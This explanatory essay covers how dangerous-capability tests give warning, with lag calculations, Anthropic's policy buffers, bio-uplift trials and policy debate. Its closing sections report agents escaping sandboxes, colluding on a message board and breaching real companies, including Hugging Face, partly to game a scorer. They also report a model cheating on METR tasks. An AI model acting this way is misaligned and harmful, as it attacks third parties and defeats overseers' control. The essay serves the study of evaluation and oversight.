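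If AI takes over that work slowly, with $f$ rising from 55 to 90 to 99 percent, the speedup goes from 2 to 5.7 to 10.8, and anyone who measures it can see it rising. *Takeoff speeds* predicted something like this, with people contributing only modestly by the time AI replaces them completely. But if the remaining work depends on one skill that models lack, such as judging which research is worth doing, a single new model could take the speedup from 2 to nearly 12.

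METR has started to test for that kind of judgement. It asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. It also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That suggests an important part of research still depends on people. But a count of useful designs has the same weakness as a count of completed attacks, because it can stay at zero until a model is very close to succeeding.

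## How much time a warning leaves

A warning comes in time only if the margin is longer than the developer needs to confirm the result and put safeguards in place. In the toy calculation that introduced this condition, ability grew by a fixed amount each month.

Many measures of ability instead double at fairly regular intervals, so it makes more sense to count the distance from the alarm to the danger in doublings. If $D$ is again the dangerous level, $A$ the level at which the test triggers, and $T$ the time that ability takes to double, that distance is $\log_2(D/A)$ doublings, and

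$$\text{time left} = T\log_2\frac{D}{A} - \tau - t_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{respond}}$$

As before, $\tau$ is the time between tests, and the last two terms are how long testing and responding take. If the result is negative, a model can reach the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready.

Suppose the test triggers at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings below it. Tests come every three months, analysis takes one month and the safeguards take six, for a total of ten months. The table uses three doubling times from recent trends in time horizons. The other inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real dangerous ability.

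| Doubling time | Time for two doublings | Time left | Highest trigger that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | +4 months | About 37% of the dangerous level |
| 4 months | 8 months | −2 months | About 18% |
| 89 days | 5.8 months | About −4 months | About 9% |

The last column sets the alarm below the danger level by a number of doublings equal to the ten months divided by the doubling time. If danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the alarm would have to go off at about 15 hours, 7 hours or a little under 4 hours, depending on the doubling time.

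An elicitation gap also shrinks the buffer, by one doubling if testers elicit only half of a model's true time horizon. A gap as large as AISI's sevenfold difference between small and large token budgets would remove 2.8 doublings, more than the whole buffer in this example.

A developer could also keep the trigger where it is and work faster. Continuous testing would save three months, which is enough at a doubling time of four months but not at 89 days. Building the safeguards before the alarm goes off would save six months, which is enough even at 89 days, with only about two months to spare.

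If a developer pauses after the warning, its own models stop improving while the engineers work, which saves the same six months. But competitors' models can keep improving, and users can still find better ways to elicit abilities from a model that is already available.

### Tests that can miss

The formula assumes that a test always raises an alarm at $A$. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that sometimes fail to raise one.

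The analysis uses a single scale for danger, $y$, on which an AI model's true level is $y_t$. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The analysis assumes that tests never exaggerate danger, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. The test sensitivity, $r(y)$, is the rate at which tests detect danger at level $y$, given that no test for a higher level has detected anything.

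To find out how far the estimate is likely to fall short, divide the range between $\hat{y}$ and $y_t$ into thin slices of width $du$. The tests in a slice at level $u$ all miss with probability $1 - r(u)\,du$, which is very close to $e^{-r(u)\,du}$. The estimate stays at or below $\hat{y}$ only if the tests miss in every slice. Multiplying those probabilities gives

$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

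If sensitivity has the same value $k$ everywhere, this becomes $e^{-k(y_t - \hat{y})}$. The average shortfall, which Bova and colleagues call the bias, then approaches $1/k$ as models become more dangerous. Danger has also risen past a threshold by an average of $1/k$ by the time the tests detect that a model has crossed it, provided there are tests for high enough levels.

In terms of the earlier example, let one unit of $y$ be one doubling, with the alarm still two doublings below the danger.

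| Sensitivity $k$ | Average lag | Lag at a 4-month doubling time | Chance of no alarm by the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per doubling | Half a doubling | 2 months | 2% |
| 0.5 per doubling | 2 doublings | 8 months | 37% |

With the weaker tests, the average lag is as long as the buffer and leaves the developer no time for analysis or safeguards.

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and get an average lag of 0.5 steps for the more sensitive set and 1.5 for the weaker one. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. The lag for the weaker tests is 1.5 instead of 2 because the average leaves out the cases, a little under 10 percent of the total, in which they never detect the crossing.

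The results get much worse if the testers run out of resources. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, just past the threshold, the better tests miss the crossing about 10 percent of the time and the weaker ones about 40 percent. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

These numbers illustrate how the model works and don't estimate how good real tests are. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that $r(y)$ is hard to infer from published results, which usually report how often an AI passed a group of tasks. They also think their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model is probably too optimistic in treating each further slice of tests as a fresh chance of detection. If all the tests share a harness that discards the AI's reasoning, they can all miss for the same reason.

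### Racing developers and where to put new tests

In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, developers spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back as competition increases. The cuts are an assumption based on earlier models of technology races in which companies give up safety to be first.

At first, the tests that developers paid for early on track the danger well, and the shortfall even shrinks. Once models pass the levels those tests cover, a large error appears just beyond the threshold, and the chance of noticing the crossing becomes "abysmal". The accurate early estimates would give observers good reason to trust the later, inaccurate ones.

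Competition can also lead developers to make fewer, larger jumps between models. Testers then have fewer results to show how danger grows with ability, and their estimates can suddenly become less accurate from one model to the next.

Bova and colleagues also ask where testers with a limited budget should add new tests. If testers concentrate on levels just above the current estimate, which is already too low, they aim too low again and the error builds up. If danger starts to rise faster, they may notice late because they expected the old trend to continue.

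The other option is to spend the whole testing budget on tests around the threshold. Those tests detect nothing for a long time, so nobody sees the trend towards the threshold. A government or developer might take the lack of detections as reassurance, cut the testing budget and let development speed up. When a test finally detects something, nobody has prepared a response.

Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between the two. They also warn against starting late, because testers would then have to spend more in less time, with less evidence about where the danger is heading.

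### Buffers and intervals in Anthropic's policies

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests were to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger. Anthropic made this sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could safely continue during testing.

We can convert these multiples into months using a later estimate. Anthropic (2025) estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. It multiplied a 4.2-fold annual increase in training compute by 2.8 for better algorithms and by 3 for improvements made after training, though the factor of 3 was an informal guess. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about six months. The policy also required quarterly tests, which would therefore leave at least three months of the buffer.

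Compute can build up much faster than that within a single training run. If a run reaches the trigger after two weeks and continues at a constant speed, it will have used four times that compute by the end of week eight and six times by the end of week twelve. In that case, the fourfold rule protects the developer, because a test due every three months could come too late.

The fourfold rule also works better than a fixed schedule when research speeds up. Anthropic defined a "dramatic acceleration" as growth of about a thousandfold a year. At that pace a sixfold buffer lasts about three months, so a quarterly test could use up all of it. A test after every fourfold increase would still leave about three weeks, but running the tests and building safeguards would take as long as before.

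When Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between tests to six months, it dropped the buffer but kept the fourfold rule. At the 35-fold rate, that rule would require a test after a little under five months. If Anthropic had kept the buffer, about six weeks of it would have been left in the worst case. Anthropic wanted to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, which would have left less than two weeks to respond. For a model just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase.

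The 2025 policy also defined a precursor by task length. Anthropic would rule out that a model could automate AI research if evidence showed that the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Going from two hours to eight is two doublings, so the timing of the warning could shift by as much as the whole buffer in the worked example, depending on how strictly testers read that range.

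Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the policy's main sections set neither a buffer nor a compute interval. If ability doubles every 89 days, it can grow fourfold in six months. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which may be some time after the model became more dangerous.

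### How long safeguards take

When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, it was already preparing the stricter protections required at the next level of ability. It expected these to take substantial effort and to become binding within a year or two. It activated them in May 2025, about 20 months later.

The work may have needed less than 20 months, since Anthropic had no model that required the protections for most of that time. But the protections could hardly have been ready within weeks of an alarm. The security standard was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers from stealing the weights, and Anthropic expected that roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees would have to work on security. The safeguards against misuse had to withstand experts who tried to get around them, and Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours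 for each subject.

If a developer began 20 months of work only when the alarm went off, AI capability would double almost three times before the work was finished at a doubling time of seven months, five times at four months and nearly seven times at 89 days. To leave enough time, the alarm would have to be set at about 1/7, 1/32 or 1/115 of the dangerous level, respectively, even if testing took no time. Anthropic avoided this problem by starting early.

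Emergency measures can be much quicker. The 2025 policy allowed temporary protections if the permanent ones were not ready, provided they gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples were blocking some answers, switching users to a weaker model for the dangerous subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights.

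Security against the best state hackers would take much longer, possibly years, and a company might have to stop developing new models to achieve it. The 2025 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. Anthropic now plans "moonshot" research projects to look for unconventional ways to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Researchers don't yet know what will work, so nobody can confidently predict how long these projects will take.

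Suppose state-level security takes three years to put in place. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, it will double nine times in that period, so the warning would have to come at 1/512 of the dangerous level. If danger began with 40-hour tasks, developers would have to start when models could handle tasks of about five minutes. Leading models passed that point long ago. A capability test therefore can't serve as the signal to begin work on state-level security, and developers have to do the work in advance or be willing to stop for a long time.

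Anthropic's first policy relied on a promise to pause, so a sixfold buffer could work even if the safeguards took much longer than six months. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would also lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The promise in the current policy is narrower. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay will last only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause. If Anthropic keeps training, the months spent on safeguards again reduce the margin.

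### A gap that nobody can predict

All these calculations require a value for $D/A$, the distance between the precursor and the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no method for predicting how large this distance will be, or whether there will be any. A single underlying improvement could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

More precursors would not necessarily leave more time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a small increase in scale might take a model from having few of them to having them all. A developer that planned to respond in stages would then get every warning at once.

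A moderate can reply that this is an engineering problem. If the gap may be small, developers can set the alarm threshold lower and test more often. A sensitive enough test will catch nearly any ability that grows gradually. It will also produce false alarms, but a developer can decide how many to accept.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer thinks the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to six doublings. The developer needs ten months to test and respond, which is 2.5 doublings at a doubling time of four months. If it sets the alarm at the precursor, it has a 58 percent chance of being ready in time. To raise that to 90 percent, it must set the alarm 1.9 doublings lower, at a little more than a quarter of the precursor's level.

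On average, the alarm then goes off almost 20 months before the danger, although the developer needs only ten. If the gap turns out to be six doublings, the alarm is more than two and a half years early. A company that merely starts building safeguards can probably accept that, but one that has promised to stop training would lose a great deal of money with no sign of danger to justify it.

The reply works only if the developer knows something about the gap. Here the extra 1.9 doublings depended on the invented range of zero to six. If there is also a substantial chance that ability will jump from below the lower trigger straight past the danger point, lowering the trigger won't raise the odds to 90 percent. Testing more often won't either, if the jump happens between one saved copy of the model and the next. The evidence for gradual growth therefore matters more to the moderate's case than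 the choice of buffer.

Developers also have to keep a cautious test in place once it starts causing delays. Anthropic planned from the start that if a test turned out to trigger more than sixfold too early, it would replace the test before resuming training. This was a sensible way to avoid needless pauses, but it also limited the buffer to about six months at 35-fold growth a year.

In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed one of its triggers for stricter safeguards. Its original policy required them once a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic had come to believe they were unnecessary at that level of ability, so reaching it would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation.

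## Results that neither confirm nor rule out danger

Real test results often leave people unable to decide whether a model is safe or dangerous, because showing that it is safe takes different evidence from showing that it is dangerous. The worked examples so far have left out this possibility, since each test in them either sets off an alarm or doesn't.

Many models do too well on tests for anyone to call the risk low, but the tasks aren't realistic enough to convince others that the risk is high. In the earlier invented example, the model that passed an easy proxy test was in this position, with a 17 percent chance of being dangerous.

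Whether 17 percent is enough to act on depends on what the action costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm a measure would prevent if it is, and $c$ the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

$$pH > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{H}$$

Suppose the harm would cost $10 billion. A filter that prevents it for $100 million is worth building if the probability of harm is above 1 percent, while a pause that prevents it for $5 billion is worth it only above 50 percent. At 17 percent, the developer should build the filter and continue without pausing. People with very different views of the risk can agree on the filter, but a developer that wants the whole industry to pause has to convince others that danger is more likely than not. Someone who includes human extinction in the harm will want to pause at a far lower probability, which is one reason pessimists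 don't accept doubt as grounds for continuing.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for models able to help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not determined that the model needed them. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that it might not be able to clear the next ones. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, did not claim to know that Opus 4 was risky, but said that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out".

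Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one of the tests behind this judgement. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70 percent.

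Opus 4 fell short of 70 percent, but its score had a margin of error of 13 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 50 to 76 percent. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, give or take 11 points, which put even the top of its range well below 70. Anthropic could use the test to clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4, and it assigned their safeguards accordingly. But every plan written with Opus 4 contained critical failures, so the result did not clearly demonstrate danger either.

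Results from quicker tests looked more alarming. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48 percent on a set of virology questions, compared with an average of 22 percent for human experts, and had beaten the human baseline on all four parts of a laboratory benchmark. But Epoch AI had found in 2025 that models were quickly reaching the top of the public biology benchmarks, and that it was unclear what this implied about the risk of an actual weapon.

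Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether its models had crossed the threshold. It didn't know how skilled a real attacker would be, and its tests used proxies for the dangerous work. Experts also disagreed about how important tacit knowledge is, meaning the practical skill that people usually pick up by working in a lab.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier give a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, Anthropic's test results are more worrying than they look, but someone who thinks bench skills matter more could conclude that the same results are less worrying than they look.

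Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It would give a model this capable the stricter safeguards anyway, so it saves the expensive trial for weaker models that might not need them. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means that nobody collects trial data on the strongest models, and that data might persuade other companies or a government.

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons. It was now less clear whether models had reached the next threshold, at which they could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new tests for this threshold, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent assessments.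 As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test of this kind in May.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas the planning trial tested what people could write.

Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use,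 and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

So few participants succeeded that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

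Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 percent chance that AI helped at all.

AI seemed most useful for growing cells. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one step. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

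The trial may also have understated what the models could do. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and more practised users might have got better help. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, whereas a real attacker would have to.

The results reduced some of the disagreement among experts. According to reflections by a researcher who helped run the trial (METR, 2026), most specialists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after people saw the results and one another's predictions. The trial also showed how well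 novices do without AI, which people had disputed, so a future trial will be easier to interpret.

A trial like this takes too long to settle whether a developer should release a particular model. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as some biology benchmarks, but four people worked on it for more than a year. The METR researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. If a trial found a problem, a developer could then tighten its safeguards, though this would not help with a model whose weights were already public.

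When it introduced version 3 of its responsible scaling policy on 24 February 2026, Anthropic also said it had supported an "extensive wet-lab trial" whose results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic did not name the trial, but the description fits one by Hong and colleagues, which received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found. On the same day, Karnofsky said the results of a trial Anthropic had used were still to come, although Hong and colleagues had dated their paper six days earlier. It may be the same trial, but nobody has confirmed this.

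### Cyberattack and long tasks

OpenAI went through a similar but much shorter period of doubt about cyberattack, lasting about seven months. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* reports that OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in February 2026 as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached that level.

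OpenAI's public doubt about the Critical threshold lasted less than a month, whereas Anthropic was still unsure about known biological weapons after nine months. One likely reason is that testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see within hours how far it gets, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a dangerous pathogen. If so, developers should expect doubt to last longer when the dangerous task is harder to simulate.

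Tests do not always settle whether a model is dangerous. When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes cheated on the tasks. METR's estimate of its 50 percent time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting a success obtained by cheating as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the work honestly.

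Going from 11 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is a year and a half of progress, so the uncertainty about this one model was larger than most of the buffers in the worked examples. If danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the model would be well below the dangerous level by the lowest estimate and above it by the other two.

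METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Two of the three estimates were far beyond that limit. METR's updated task set, published in November, includes much longer tasks, but these take more time and money to build and run, so testers may struggle to produce long enough tasks as models improve.

A developer can also claim that risk is low without enough evidence to show it. METR criticised Anthropic's February report on automated research for not adequately supporting its risk rating of "very low", which is different from finding that the risk was high.

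### Karnofsky changes his mind

In 2023, Anthropic planned to add safeguards when one of its models crossed a threshold, and hoped to use the test results to persuade other companies and governments to require the same. In explaining version 3 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that this had mostly not happened. Models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, and the company's own uncertainty weakened its argument to others.

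Anthropic also said it changed the policy because the politics of AI had shifted towards competition and growth, and because some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those protections so that they were easy to satisfy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

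Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and, as GovAI notes, led the work on version 3. In a personal account of the reasons for it, he called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" for AI. Companies would have had to reach this line before they imposed much risk on the world, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He now expects a developer to become unable to show that risk is low long before it can convince most people that risk is high.

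His main example was Anthropic's May 2025 decision to add safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite considerable effort and a well-funded trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This changed Karnofsky's view of what a company should do when it reaches a threshold alone. The early proposals for responsible scaling policies allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer could continue if less careful competitors were pressing ahead, provided it openly declared that its work was no longer safe and that the danger was immediate. Karnofsky thinks this overestimated how much the world would learn from capability tests and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until someone proved it safe. If a company invoked the clause while the evidence was still unclear, he expects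 that nobody would be alarmed and nothing would happen.

He expects a pause by one company to fare no better in such circumstances. People would see it as a false alarm, and competitors might find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He does not rule out that a company should one day pause alone to raise the alarm. But he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on what evidence other people would find convincing.

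Karnofsky also described how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The policy's security requirements would then have forced a pause, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be strong enough. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

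A promise to pause can therefore make a test less trustworthy. It forces the developer to act on a clear result, but when the result is unclear, it gives the people interpreting it a strong incentive to judge the model safe. Under version 3, Anthropic can report a high level of risk without automatically having to stop, which Karnofsky expects to make its reports more honest. However, an honest report of high risk may not lead to any action.

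Karnofsky still thinks the policies achieved part of what he wanted. He says he mainly hoped they would make companies build safeguards urgently, try out rules that governments could adopt, and spread a shared understanding of the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He also wishes Anthropic had not given such a strong impression that it would stop on its own.

His financial interest in a policy that lets Anthropic continue, which he disclosed in 2023, is a reason for caution about his conclusions. His account of the pressure inside the company is more persuasive because it does not flatter Anthropic.

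GovAI first reacted badly to the new policy, then became more positive. Its researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not keep. But they disagree with Karnofsky about the value of a pause as a signal, because they think it could have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and spurred others to act. They also argue that if companies can solve the problem only by acting together, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

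### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no such moment of agreement would come. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent of students reported it.

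Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without looking foolish. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire, but it doesn't do this. He thought nothing would play the alarm's role for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and that people could always find a respectable reason to think such AI was still far away.

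Yudkowsky did not expect experts to raise the alarm in time. He recalled that two years before Wilbur Wright and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur had thought it was fifty years away. At a conference, Yudkowsky had asked prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. He took their hesitation to mean that they could not predict even the near future in much detail.

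He was writing about how close such AI was, not about tests for dangerous abilities, and responsible scaling policies did not yet exist. But those policies can be seen as attempts to build the alarm he said was missing. If everyone agrees beforehand what a test result will mean, nobody has to risk looking foolish by being the first to react. When Anthropic triggered its own threshold in 2025, though, it could tell others only that it was not sure, and they remained free to ignore it.

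Karnofsky's experience supports Yudkowsky's prediction that people would not agree, but for a partly different reason. People in the experiment could plainly see the smoke and still waited for one another, whereas experts in biology disagree about whether there are any signs of danger. Better tests might settle that disagreement, but they would not by themselves stop people from waiting for one another. Developers paused after several incidents in 2026, which shows that they will sometimes stop, but by then their agents had already acted outside the limits set for them.

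### What companies did while still unsure

Moderates can reply that a developer does not need everyone to agree before it protects its own model. Anthropic's policy led it to install safeguards for Opus 4 simply because it was no longer confident that the model was safe.

One safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous information about weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection.

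Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of dangerous questions. As of February 2026, it knew of no such jailbreak that had become public since it installed the classifiers. Testers had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models this resistant without something like the policy, because the work required help from many teams with other priorities.

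The METR researcher also supports acting before the evidence is conclusive. Classifiers of this kind probably took teams of engineers months to build, and starting early gives a company time to learn from mistakes, such as blocking harmless scientific questions.

These safeguards also had a large gap, which shows that a developer can respond to a warning in time and still leave a model exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

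When evidence of danger is uncertain, the 
safeguards easiest to justify are those a company can afford on its own. GovAI points out that version 3 keeps all the protections Anthropic already had. But security against theft by states would cost far more, and Anthropic now recommends it for the whole industry and no longer promises to provide it alone.

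## Harm that occurs before the tests are finished

Anthropic decided which protections to apply to Opus 4 just before releasing it, and under many policies that use evaluations to trigger action, developers make their main decision at that point. By then, the developer has already been running the model. If a model can do serious harm during that time, even an accurate test that finishes just before release comes too late to prevent it.

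### Where a model can act before release

A developer trains a model, tests it, lets its own staff use it and then releases it, though these stages overlap. The model can act on the world at every stage if it has software tools and internet access.

| Stage | Can the model act outside the company? | Can someone steal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, if its practice tasks involve tools and it can get online | Yes, once the developer saves a copy of the weights |
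| Testing | Yes, often without its usual safeguards | Yes |
| Internal use | Yes, with whatever access staff give it | Yes |
| Public release | Yes, usually with safeguards but for far more users | Yes, or anyone can download it if the developer publishes the weights |

Trying to find the most a model can do makes the test itself more dangerous, because testers switch off the filters that would block dangerous requests and may give the model the internet access that a real attacker would have. Shevlane and colleagues saw a danger in tests of self-replication that turned out in 2026 to apply to tests of cyberattack as well.

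### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

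Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had obtained each answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted answers they already had.

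Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate what agents were doing to its internal systems. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the attack. It told the public a day later.

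OpenAI had seen several earlier signs. Around 26 May, about 46 days before the break-in, an internal team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

A second alert came on 5 July, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with new protections and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although on-call staff had known about the message board since June.

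OpenAI had two weeks between the first security alert and the break-in. That was enough time to stop the tests, since it stopped them within about a day of a later alert on 19 July. But the people who saw the first alert did not treat it as a reason to stop. Stopping in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents might have tried again in a later test.

METR did not check this timeline. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, and the two organisations agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

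### Six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

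Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

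The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

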